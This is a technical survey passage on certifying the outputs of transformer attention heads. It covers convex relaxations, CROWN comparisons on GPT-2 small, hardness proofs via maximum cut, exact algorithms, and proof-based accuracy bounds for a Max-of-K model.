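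$$r^{\text{pp}} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \sum_j a_j\, h_j^{\max} .$$

A greedy procedure finds this maximum exactly. It starts from $\hat a$ and moves attention from the keys with the lowest $h_j^{\max}$ to those with the highest until it reaches a limit. With the intervals already computed, this takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys. The result also shows which attention pattern produces the bound. A small increase in one key's $h_j^{\max}$ raises the bound by that increase times the key's weight in this pattern.

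The gap is at most $\Delta R$, where $R$ is half the distance between the highest and lowest values that any keys can reach. The number of keys doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer input makes the guarantee worse only if it widens the scores or the values. The two-key example shows that no analysis could improve the formula by more than a factor of two.

The certificate does much better when one key always wins. If one key's score stays at least γ above all the others, then for $n$ keys the gap is at most

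$$\frac{4(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}\,R .$$

With four keys and a lead of 10, this is about 0.05 per cent of $R$. In the Max-of-K head, the largest number has a lead of that size when it exceeds the others by about eight. Separate intervals therefore loosen the bound only slightly when the largest number is far ahead, and most of the looseness comes from near ties.

### Keeping the product of attention and change

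To get second-order accuracy, a certificate has to keep the products that the intervals discard. Let $u_j$ be the change in token $j$ and $a_j$ the attention on that token. The head weights each change by its attention, so its output contains the product $a_j u_j$. Ataei's second method, the exponential cone relaxation, makes every such product a separate variable.

The relaxation first lists the number 1, all the token changes and all the attention weights in one long vector, then forms the moment matrix, a table of the products of every pair of entries. For an actual input, the matrix is this vector multiplied by its transpose, so it has rank one. An optimiser can't impose that condition efficiently, because the set of rank-one matrices isn't convex. The relaxation requires only that the matrix $X$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\top}Xv$ is never negative for any vector $v$.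 Because the scores and the output are linear functions of the matrix entries, a solver can then find the highest output over all permitted matrices.

Further constraints tie each product to its factors. For example, a weight between its two limits satisfies $(a_j - a_j^{\text{lo}})(a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j) \ge 0$, which limits the entry that stands for $a_j^2$. When Ataei replaced this constraint on small synthetic heads with the weaker condition that that entry is at most $a_j$, the gap shrank roughly as the radius to the power 1.1 to 1.35, compared with a power of 2 for the full relaxation.

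For the softmax, let $t_j$ be the logarithm of the weight $a_j$, which equals the score minus $\log\sum_l e^{s_l}$, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The inequality $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ describes a convex set, called the exponential cone, which current solvers accept directly. The reverse inequality, $a_j \le e^{t_j}$, isn't convex, so the relaxation only requires $a_j$ to lie below the chord of the exponential. If $t_j$ can vary over an interval of width $w_j$, the chord is never more than $a_j^{\text{hi}} w_j^2/8$ above the curve. The width shrinks in proportion to the radius, so this error shrinks with the square of the radius.

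On the two-key example, the relaxation returns the true maximum to within the solver's precision. For a general head with true maximum $p^{\star}$, Ataei proves that its value $r^{\exp}$ satisfies

$$r^{\exp} - p^{\star} \;\le\; \max_{d}\sum_j d_j\chi_j \;+\; \eta R \;+\; \frac12\sum_j \big(a_j^{\text{hi}} - a_j^{\text{lo}}\big)\,\nu_j .$$

The chord loosens the upper bound by the sum of $d_j\chi_j$ over all keys, where $d_j$ is the extra attention that the relaxation can give key $j$. This extra attention can't exceed the chord's largest error for that key, and its total over all keys can't exceed $1-\sum_j a_j^{\text{lo}}$. The factor $\chi_j$ is the most the key's value could exceed the head's output, plus a small allowance. It is zero if the value can't exceed the output, so misplaced attention on a low-value key doesn't loosen an upper bound.

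The term $\eta R$ covers the part of a score that arises when the query and a key change together. That part is at most $\eta$ in size, and $\eta$ is zero when the query is fixed. The last sum multiplies the uncertainty in each key's attention by $\nu_j$, the furthest its value can move from where it started. All three terms shrink with the square of the radius, and a program can compute them before deciding whether the relaxation is worth solving.

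Ataei also shows that the relaxation can't do better than second order in general. If the moving key in the two-key example ranges over a disc, with its score depending on one axis and its value on the other, a gap proportional to $\rho^2$ remains. For $\lambda = \tfrac12$, he measured a gap between $0.0080\rho^2$ and $0.0122\rho^2$.

Solving the relaxation numerically can make the bound unsound, because the solver stops at an approximate answer that may be slightly too low. In a trial run, the answer was too low on 230 of 60,154 instances, by up to 0.00066 below a value that the problem could actually reach. Ataei therefore computes an upper bound from the multipliers that the solver attaches to the constraints, after correcting their signs where necessary. This bound holds however inaccurate the multipliers are. On GPT-2, it is only about two ten-millionths higher than the solver's answer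 in the median case.

### Separate maxima and one joint maximum

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) had already described a limit of this kind for ReLU networks. Fast verifiers of that time bounded each ReLU separately, and even the best convex bound on a single ReLU left a gap that none of them could close. The paper suggested several ways around the limit, including semidefinite methods that account for interactions between neurons in a layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past it by bounding each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The limit depends on how much of the network the verifier bounds in one step. Vertex-Softmax likewise tightens its bound by treating the softmax and the average that follows it together, and the exponential cone relaxation goes further by treating the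 whole head as one unit.

Ataei's version of the barrier concerns curvature. Consider the sum $x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$, where the vector $x$ can move up to a distance $\rho$ from zero in any direction. The sum is the squared length of $x$, so its maximum is $\rho^2$. A verifier that handles each square separately bounds $x_i$ between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ and draws a straight line above the curve $x_i^2$. The line must be at least $\rho^2$ high at both ends, so it is at least $\rho^2$ high everywhere between them. Adding up the $d$ lines gives a bound of at least $d\rho^2$, which is loose because the coordinates can't all reach $\rho$ at once.

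A line above both ends is at least $\rho^2$ high in the middle whatever its slope, so α-CROWN can't remove the excess by adjusting its slopes. Ataei proves this for one layer of operations. For several layers, he proves that the leading part of the excess remains as the radius shrinks, provided the slopes approach the true derivatives.

More generally, suppose the curved part of a function is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}\mathcal{Q}\delta$ for a change δ of length at most ρ, and that it comes from operations on single numbers that all curve upwards. Then

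$$\text{true maximum} = \tfrac12\rho^2\,\lambda_{\max}(\mathcal{Q}), \qquad \text{bound from separate operations} \ge \tfrac12\rho^2\,\operatorname{tr}\mathcal{Q} .$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{Q}$ and tr, the trace, is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The two are equal when a single direction accounts for all the curvature, but when the curvature is spread evenly over many directions, the bound is too large by a factor equal to the number of directions. Layer normalisation computes the variance of a token's coordinates, and for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, this effect alone inflates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767.

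Each product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate in an attention score adds at least the product of their half-widths to the excess. This is also the gap of a McCormick plane at the centre of its rectangle. These contributions add up in full, even when the products themselves would cancel in the real score.

To test the prediction, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and isolated the second-order part of the block's effect on each head in the next block. Over 132 cases, the sum of the separate maxima was a median of 140 times the joint maximum. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were slightly looser than predicted, at 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of the separate maxima, and they were nearly always loosest in the cases with the largest predicted excess. The spread of the curvature over many directions explained a factor of about 11. Most of the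 rest came from terms that should have cancelled and from products whose two factors don't peak at the same input.

The factor of 140 applies only to what remains of a block's response after subtracting the best linear approximation. For small changes, the linear part makes up most of the response, so the factor does not measure how loose CROWN's bound is on the whole block.

### Tests on the heads of GPT-2 small

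Ataei tested all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks, on five ordinary sentences of about 20 tokens each. For every token, he let the vector that the head reads vary within a ball around its original value, with a radius set as a percentage of the original vector's length. He certified the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output.

This setup isolates the attention step and is much narrower than a robustness test of GPT-2. A change to a real word would pass through the embedding, any earlier blocks and a layer normalisation before reaching the head. The balls surround the normalised vectors, so they also contain vectors that the normalisation could not produce.

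The table compares the certificates for heads that read five tokens. Each figure is the median gap over 720 cases, as a percentage of the output's possible range.

| Query and radius | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Pattern polytope | Exponential cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.39% |
| Fixed, 1% | 1,120% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Fixed, 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
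| Varying, 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.93% |
| Varying, 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Varying, 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

With the query fixed, each score depends on only one token, and Ataei could compute the exact worst case, so the gaps in those rows are exact. With a varying query, he measured the gaps from the highest output a search found, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller than the table shows.

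With the query fixed, the exponential cone certificate's gap grew roughly with the square of the radius, as the theory predicts. The measured exponent was 2.04, compared with 1.04 for the pattern polytope. CROWN's gap also grew roughly with the square of the radius, although no theorem guarantees this. This is probably because CROWN's linear bounds preserve the simplest part of the link between a key's score and its value. At small radii, this made CROWN tighter than the pattern polytope, which keeps none of the link.

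CROWN's gap has a larger constant factor than the exponential cone's. With the query fixed, the gaps of CROWN and α-CROWN were about four to five times as large as the exponential cone's at every radius. With a varying query, CROWN's were 8 to 22 times as large and α-CROWN's 7 to 18 times. The exponential cone was tighter in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96 per cent of them. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the typical ratio by less than 0.1 per cent, as expected if the excess gap doesn't depend on the slopes.

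The tighter bounds take much longer to compute. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The exponential cone relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with the query fixed and 22 seconds with it varying, over a thousand times as long as CROWN. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, because the moment matrix gains nearly 200 rows with each token. Ataei describes a smaller version that satisfies the same error bound and whose size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but he hasn't measured how much accuracy it loses in practice.

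Even this certificate is tight only for very small changes. GPT-2's scores are very sensitive to their inputs, and the second-order theory is informative only for changes below about 0.4 per cent of a token's length. With a varying query and a radius of 0.2 per cent, the gap was under a tenth of the output's range in every case. At 1 per cent, with heads attending to five, nine or thirteen tokens, the gap was that small in only 37 per cent of cases. Even the pattern polytope is nearly exact when one key always dominates, but Ataei could certify a dominant key in only two of 6,480 cases.

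The size of the remaining gap depended on which keys had uncertain attention. Ataei found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the total error of the chords and the gap. Weighting each key's error by how far its value could exceed the output raised the correlation to 0.91. Many heads have a lot of uncertainty on keys whose values are too low to matter.

Branch-and-bound, here halving one score's interval at a time, can shrink the gap further. On one sentence at a radius of 1 per cent, up to 24 solves per head reduced the median gap from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent of the output's range. At 22 seconds each, 24 solves take about nine minutes for a single head reading five tokens. In these runs the program split the key with the largest chord error. On 72 of the heads, this rule left a median gap of 2.9 per cent, while a rule that compared the error bounds for both halves of every possible split and chose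 the best left 1.3 per cent. The program made these choices using only the weights and the input set, without an explanation of what any head does.

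## What exact solvers can and cannot do with softmax attention

Ataei used splitting to tighten a bound, but splitting can also give exact answers. A complete verifier keeps dividing the problem until it has either proved the property or found an input that breaks it. Given enough time, it never raises a false alarm. Complete verifiers work best on ReLU networks, because splitting turns them into a finite number of linear pieces, which it cannot do with softmax attention.

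### Splitting a ReLU network into linear pieces

A ReLU unit is active and outputs its input unchanged when that input is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once a verifier has assumed a state for every unit, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can check exactly whether any input with those states breaks the property.

Bollig gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers:

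$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2) .$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never falls below $x_1$. Simple interval bounds show that the last two units contribute $x_2$ and 0, so only the first unit needs a split. If it is active, the output is $x_1 - x_2 + x_2 = x_1$. If it is inactive, the output is $x_2$, which is at least $x_1$ because the unit's input, $x_1 - x_2$, is not positive. The property holds in both cases, so two checks prove it for every input in the range.

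A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats each undecided unit as a choice between two states. It assumes a state for one unit after another and uses a linear solver to check whether the resulting inequalities can all hold. If they contradict each other, it goes back and tries another combination, skipping any that contain the same contradiction.

A mixed-integer program does the same job with a variable δ for each undecided unit, which must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $x$ lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, its output $y$ satisfies

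$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-\delta) .$$

These inequalities force $y = x$ when δ = 1 and $y = 0$ when δ = 0. The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then branches on the δs that have fractional values in the solution.

With $n$ undecided units there are up to $2^n$ combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Running times are also hard to predict. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a verifier from the SMT tradition. On one of the paper's benchmark families, the verifier found a satisfying input for one query in 2.6 seconds and for another in 1,020 seconds, and it reached the one-hour limit on several others without an answer.

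### Exponentials and products

ReLU networks can be expressed in linear real arithmetic, the language of statements about real numbers that use addition, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm can determine whether any statement in this language is true. Bollig's procedure does this with Büchi automata, simple machines that read infinite strings, in this case the digits of real numbers.

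Softmax attention involves exponentials, products of query and key coordinates, and products of attention weights and values. No one knows whether an algorithm can decide all statements that combine addition, multiplication and exponentials. This matters little for one head and a bounded set of inputs, because a solver can compute the worst case to any accuracy by splitting the set into enough pieces, but the number of pieces needed makes this difficult.

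On the interval from 0 to 1, the chord and tangent that enclose the exponential are 0.21 apart. Splitting the interval at 0.5 reduces the average distance to 0.05, but no number of splits reduces it to zero. For a product $xy$, splitting the range of $x$ in half only halves the average gap of the McCormick planes. A score in a head of width 32 is the sum of 32 such products. To halve every gap, a verifier would have to split 32 ranges, which can produce $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

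*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch-and-bound to these operations with a program called GenBaB. It begins with ordinary linear bounds and splits only if they fail to prove the property. At each step, it picks an input to a nonlinear operation and splits that input's range in two. It discards every subproblem whose margin has a positive lower bound, and continues until none is left or time runs out.

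For a ReLU, the only sensible place to cut is zero. For other operations, GenBaB looks for the cut that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on its two sides. In the exponential example, 0.55 is slightly better than 0.5 because the curve bends more towards the upper end. GenBaB computes the best cuts in advance and stores them in a table it can reuse for every input to the same model. It chooses which number to split by estimating the gain from each candidate, using linear bounds it has already computed.

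GenBaB raised the share of verified instances from 4 to 60 per cent on a network with sine activations. It also handles the multiplications and divisions in vision transformers, and it is part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the annual verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

Exact answers for softmax attention have come only from very small cases. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that SMT, mixed-integer programming and nonlinear branch-and-bound do not scale to dense softmax attention. In their tests, branch-and-bound took minutes per case with only four keys. Ataei used the commercial optimiser Gurobi to find exact worst cases for synthetic heads with two to four keys and tokens of eight coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. He allowed up to 300 seconds per case, and for 40 of the three-key cases he had to use the best output a search had found instead.

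### Replacing the softmax

Another way to get exact answers is to change the model. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which avoids the exponential, as Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on the leftmost key with the highest score, and average hard attention divides the weight equally among the keys tied for the highest score.

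With hard attention, the Max-of-K head would attend only to the largest number, and its near ties would disappear. So a proof about the hard-attention version would not cover the inputs where the trained model has the smallest margins.

Sparsemax is closer to softmax. It takes the scores and returns the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to one. With two keys whose scores differ by $t$, the higher-scoring key gets weight $(1+t)/2$ until $t$ reaches 1, and all the weight after that. For scores of 0.5 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.62 and 0.38 from softmax. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so integer variables can describe it.

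Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, worked out the encoding. For scores sorted in descending order, $\hat u_1 \ge \hat u_2 \ge \dots$, the number of keys with positive weight is the largest $k$ for which

$$\rho_k = 1 + k\,\hat u_k - \sum_{j\le k}\hat u_j$$

is positive. If that number is $m$, sparsemax subtracts $\tau = \big(\sum_{j\le m}\hat u_j - 1\big)/m$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero.

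The order of the scores can change with the input, so the program represents the sorting with a table of zero-one variables. Another zero-one variable for each key records whether $\rho_k$ is positive. With 16 keys, there are 256 + 16 = 272 zero-one variables for one query position in one head. The program also has quadratic constraints on continuous variables, from the products of queries with keys and of weights with values.

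Two techniques together made the solver about ten times faster. The first uses the limits on the scores to bound each attention weight, as interval propagation does for the softmax. The resulting intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the default range from 0 to 1. The second searches for counterexamples in successive shells around the original input, starting with the nearest, where they usually are.

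Liao and colleagues tested the method on a driver-assistance task, predicting from recent driving data when and in which direction a car will leave its lane. The sparsemax transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size, but tended to be less robust. The models also omitted the division in layer normalisation, as the first transformer verifier had done. Liao and colleagues call their approach an interim solution and found that sparsemax models performed about as well as softmax models. However, a certificate for a sparsemax model doesn't apply to a softmax model with similar accuracy, so anyone who wants this guarantee has to train and deploy the sparsemax model.

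### A graph problem inside one attention head

Part of the difficulty of solving larger cases is fundamental, though immature software may also contribute. Ataei proves that deciding whether a head's output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard even with two tokens, when both vary within boxes and one of them is the query.

The proof hides a known hard problem, maximum cut, inside the attention score. The task is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Given a graph with $m$ edges, build a matrix $B$ with one column for each point and two rows for each edge. Both rows of an edge have +1 in the column of one endpoint, −1 in the column of the other, and zeros elsewhere (in one row the signs are reversed). Let the key token carry a vector $v$ with one coordinate per point, let the query carry a vector $u$ with one coordinate per row,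 and let every coordinate range from −1 to 1. Ataei chooses the head's weights so that the key's score is

$$s = \frac{u^{\top}Bv}{4m} .$$

The score is linear in each coordinate when the others stay fixed, so it reaches its maximum with every coordinate at −1 or 1. The signs in $v$ then divide the points into two groups. An edge between the groups gives ±2 in each of its two rows, and an edge inside a group gives 0. The best $u$ makes these contributions positive, so each cut edge adds 4. The highest score is therefore the largest share of the edges that any division can cut.

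The query also attends to itself, with a score of 0. If the key's value is always 1 and the query's is always 0, the head outputs $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which increases with $s$. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, so the output is at most 0.661. If a division could cut all three, the output would reach 0.731. A verifier that proves the output stays below 0.7 therefore also proves that no division cuts all three edges. A fast exact verifier for such heads would solve maximum cut quickly on every graph.

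In this construction, the values are constant and the softmax over two keys is a simple increasing function, so all the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key. This agrees with Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's result that the softmax step over a score box requires little more than sorting.

Ataei also proves that even approximating the maximum can be hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can bound it to within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head whose score varies over an interval between 1.12 and 2 wide. To get scores of that size, he divides $u^{\top}Bv$ by an estimate of its maximum instead of by $4m$. A semidefinite program supplies an estimate that is never too low and at most 1.785 times too high. The output then ranges over less than 0.463, so an error of 1/200 of the range is less than 0.003. This corresponds to an error of at most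 0.021 in the score and at most 3.8 per cent in the number of edges. But Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within 1/16, or about 6 per cent, of the largest cut.

These theorems concern worst-case heads, in families where the number of coordinates grows without limit, so they don't show that trained heads are hard. For example, if $B$ were a single column $a$ times a single row $b$, the largest value of $u^{\top}Bv$ would be $(\sum|a_i|)(\sum|b_j|)$, which can be computed without any search. The token scores of the Max-of-K model are close to this form, and a program can detect that with a singular-value decomposition.

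The theorems also depend on using boxes, whose corners represent the possible divisions of the graph. For two tokens in balls with constant values, finding the worst case takes polynomial time. Ataei leaves open the cases with more keys or varying values. His tests on GPT-2 used balls, so the theorems can't explain the gaps he measured. Score intervals of the relevant width do occur in trained models, however. When every token could move by 1 per cent of its length, the widest certified score interval was at least 1.3 for a typical GPT-2 head.

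### An exact algorithm for a fixed query

If the query can't move, the difficulty disappears. Write $h_j$ for the value of key $j$ along the direction of interest. The head's output is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j \big/ \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the denominator is always positive, so the output exceeds a number λ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0 .$$

With a fixed query, $s_j$ and $h_j$ depend only on token $j$. If the tokens vary independently, each term can reach its maximum without affecting the others, and the largest possible value of the sum is

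$$H(\lambda) = \sum_j \max_{z_j}\, e^{s_j(z_j)}\big(h_j(z_j) - \lambda\big) .$$

Raising λ lowers every term, so $H$ decreases steadily and crosses zero exactly once. If $H(\lambda)$ is negative, no input produces an output as high as λ. If it is positive, the tokens that maximise the separate terms produce an output above λ. The exact worst case is therefore the λ at which $H(\lambda) = 0$. Ataei finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

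The earlier two-key example shows why this works where intervals failed. There the first key has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$, with $t$ between −½ and ½, and the second has score 0 and value −1. For every λ near the answer, the first key's term is largest at $t = -\tfrac12$, which gives

$$H(\lambda) = (-1-\lambda) + e^{-1/4}(1-\lambda) .$$

At λ = 0 this is −0.22, so a single evaluation proves that the output is always negative. Solving the equation gives the true maximum, −0.124. Separate intervals for the score and the value give an upper bound of +0.12 at best, which is too loose to prove that the output is negative. The equation avoids this because the same $t$ appears in the exponential and in the value, so it only pairs a value with an attention weight that some input gives it.

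Finding each term's maximum is also fast. If a token can vary within a box, its possible pairs of score and value form a polygon, and the maximum is either at a corner or at a point on an edge, which a formula locates. If the token varies within a ball or an ellipsoid instead, there are at most five points to check.

On GPT-2 small, the algorithm took a median of 0.13 seconds per head and case, compared with 10 seconds for the exponential cone relaxation with a fixed query. It also returns an input that attains the worst case. On synthetic tokens with eight coordinates, it took 0.11 seconds for ten keys and 115 seconds for ten thousand. A single head therefore doesn't need a relaxation when only the keys vary.

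The condition is restrictive, though. In the first layer, the query is fixed at any position whose own word doesn't change. In later layers, the query also depends on other words through earlier attention heads, and the tokens no longer vary independently.

The algorithm also works when the query varies, provided every token comes from an explicit list, such as a word and its synonyms. The verifier fixes the query to each of its candidates, solves $H(\lambda) = 0$, and keeps the highest result. Each term of $H$ is then a maximum over a short list. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates each has $10^{20}$ possible inputs, but only 10 × 190 = 1,900 scores between a candidate query and a candidate for another position. Every token in Max-of-K comes from a list of 64, so the algorithm can be used there too.

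For a one-layer model on discrete inputs, a generic program can therefore find the attention head's exact worst case without an explanation of its weights. The problem is harder in the robustness literature, where inputs can vary continuously within a box instead of being chosen from actual words.

### Verifying a program instead of the weights

All these methods assume a fixed input length, but some properties concern inputs of every length, such as whether a model accepts only strings with correctly matched brackets. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. This doesn't affect a model like Max-of-K, where a program could try every input.

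Jiang and colleagues verify programs in C-RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Its central operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. To recognise matched brackets, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets and records a violation wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the string if it recorded no violations and the final counts are equal.

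To verify such a program, they translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an infinite stream of values. Each count becomes a running total that increases by one whenever the condition holds. Kind 2, a model checker that relies on SMT solvers, then tries to prove that a property holds at every position of every possible stream. It can prove, for example, that two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length. Even for C-RASP, the general problem is undecidable, so the checker can't succeed on every program.

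A second tool writes C-RASP programs from examples of strings to accept and strings to reject. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate program and mostly keeps the ones that help. Synthesis and verification together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, while training a transformer such as GPT-2 on some of the same tasks could take several hours.

The guarantee covers only the program, whereas Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds hold for the trained weights. Jiang and colleagues describe C-RASP as an interpretable surrogate for transformers, but their tool learns the program from labelled strings and doesn't use a trained model's weights. Existing translations from transformers into such programs work only for a class of idealised transformers, so they can't be applied to transformers trained in the ordinary way. Even if a trained transformer and a verified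 program agreed on every example, they could still differ on a longer string, and the proof about the program would remain correct.

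## A proof built from the reverse-engineered head

Gross and colleagues get a guarantee about one model's trained weights by proving a theorem about all possible weights. They call the mathematical argument that accompanies their program $C$ by the letter $Q$. It shows that

$$C(\mathcal{M}') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(t_{\max},\,\mathcal{M}'(t))\big] \quad\text{for every model } \mathcal{M}' \text{ of this architecture.}$$

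Here $t_{\max}$ is the largest number in the input $t$, and the right-hand side is the model's accuracy. Running $C$ on a trained model $\mathcal{M}$ gives the bound $b = C(\mathcal{M})$. The weights are unknowns in $Q$, so one argument covers every model trained in the paper.

### Why a wrong explanation can't produce a false bound

Because $Q$ doesn't rely on the explanation, a mistake in the explanation can only loosen the bound. Suppose the researchers believe that the order of the input doesn't matter, and therefore write a program that assumes the least favourable order for each set of numbers. If the trained model gives the first position far more attention than the others, more inputs fail the program's check and the bound drops. The bound can't rise above the true accuracy, because the actual order is always one of the orders the program allows for.

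This resembles ablation, in which researchers test a model after replacing a supposedly unimportant part, as when they set the EQKP table to zero. Such a test shows only that the model works with the chosen replacement. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation, in which the replacement is the most harmful value the part could take on any input. If the model's answer is right with that value, it is also right with the real one, which can't be worse. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the result to grade the explanation, with a tight bound indicating accuracy and a short proof indicating simplicity.

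Finding the most harmful values separately for every input would take as long as running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues therefore work with relaxed inputs, which can combine features that never occur together in a real sequence, such as one attention pattern for the tokens and a different one for the positions. Every real input must have a relaxed counterpart on which the calculated performance is no better. They prove that the worst relaxed inputs belong to a short list, so the program has to check only that list. The researchers do this optimisation once, by hand, when they prove $Q$, whereas a verifier such as α-CROWN searches for a good bound each time it runs.

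### Brute force

The simplest program runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences and returns the share the model gets right. This makes $Q$ trivial, since the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. The bound is exact, and the proof requires no knowledge of the task's structure, the architecture or the weights.

Gross and colleagues estimate that the computation takes about $2^{47}$ floating-point operations, or roughly eight million per sequence. Counting from the matrix sizes gives only about 50,000 operations per sequence, or $2^{40}$ in total, so the published figure may be about a hundred times too high. By either estimate, each extra number in the input multiplies the total by at least 64.

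### Splitting the margin

Their main alternative is the cubic proof, so called because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It starts from the split into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path. Let $m$ be the largest number in the input, $q$ the query token in the last position and $w$ some wrong answer. With $a_j$ for the attention on position $j$ and $t_j$ for the token there, the margin of $m$ over $w$ is

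$$\big(\text{EU}_{q,m}-\text{EU}_{q,w}\big) \;+\; \sum_j a_j\big(\text{PVOU}_{j,m}-\text{PVOU}_{j,w}\big) \;+\; \sum_j a_j\big(\text{EVOU}_{t_j,m}-\text{EVOU}_{t_j,w}\big).$$

The direct path contributes the first term, which the program can read from a table. The middle term, the effect of the positions on the output, is a weighted average over the positions, so it is never lower than its value at the worst position. The proof therefore replaces the term with that value, as if the head attended only to that position. This loosens the bound only slightly because the entries of PVOU are so small.

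Applying the same argument to the last term, the effect of the tokens, would make the proof useless. If the input contains a 50 and a 20, the lowest value in the average is the contribution of the 20, which raises the logit for 20 by about 21.7 relative to the logit for 50. The proof would then have to allow for a head that puts all its attention on the 20 and gives the wrong answer. It could guarantee a correct answer for almost no inputs except the 64 that repeat a single number four times. Out of 16.8 million sequences, that gives an accuracy bound close to 0 per cent.

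The trained head could never attend to the tokens in this way. The input determines the attention scores, and a 20 next to a 50 gets practically no attention. A useful argument has to restrict the attention weights to those that some input could produce, without checking the inputs one by one.

### The softmax convexity lemma

For a fixed query token, the attention on position $j$ is proportional to a product $p_j\,g_{t_j}$, where

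$$g_x = e^{\text{EQKE}_{q,x}/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_j = e^{\text{EQKP}_{q,j}/\sqrt{d}} .$$

The factor $g_x$ depends on the token and $p_j$ on the position. Write $v_x = \text{EVOU}_{x,m}-\text{EVOU}_{x,w}$ for what full attention to token $x$ would add to the margin. The last term of the margin is then

$$T = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, g_{t_j} v_{t_j}}{\sum_j p_j\, g_{t_j}} .$$

Changing a token changes $g$ and $v$ together, which preserves the link between score and value. A verifier loses this link when it bounds the two with separate intervals.

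The lemma applies when two positions $i$ and $j$ hold different tokens, $x$ and $y$, and the rest of the sequence is fixed. $T$ then lies between its value with $x$ in both positions and its value with $y$ in both, so one of those two sequences is at least as bad as the original.

Gross and colleagues prove this by multiplying out the fractions, but there is a shorter route that uses the same trick as Ataei's exact algorithm for a fixed query. Let ρ be the value of $T$ for the mixed sequence, so that $\sum_k p_k g_{t_k}(v_{t_k}-\rho) = 0$. Define

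$$G = g_x(v_x-\rho) - g_y(v_y-\rho) .$$

Replacing the $y$ at position $j$ with $x$ changes the sum from 0 to $p_j G$. Replacing the $x$ at position $i$ with $y$ instead changes it to $-p_i G$. Since $p_i$ and $p_j$ are positive, these two sums have opposite signs unless $G = 0$. The new value of $T$ is above ρ when the sum is positive and below ρ when it is negative, so one replacement raises $T$ and the other lowers it, unless $G = 0$ and neither changes it.

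In the sequence 49, 30, 50, 20, for example, the query is 20 and the wrong answer is 49. With the average weights given earlier, and ignoring positions and the direct path, the margin of 50 over 49 is 11.9. Replacing the 30 with a second 49 lowers the margin to 5.7, and replacing the 49 with a second 30 raises it to 21.7.

A token that does less damage per unit of attention can still lower the margin more if it draws more attention away from the largest number, as in the earlier example with 40s and 49s. So the lemma doesn't imply that the worst sequence contains the token that does the most damage per unit.

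### Pure sequences

Applying the lemma repeatedly leads to what Gross and colleagues call a pure sequence. It contains at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the query token and one other number, which may appear several times. The query stays fixed because it affects every score, and the copies of the largest number stay fixed because they determine the right answer.

The sequence 12, 30, 50, 20 has two related pure sequences, 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. For each wrong answer, at least one of them has a margin no higher than the original's. Which one can depend on the wrong answer, so the proof requires the model to get both right. If it does, it must also get the original right.

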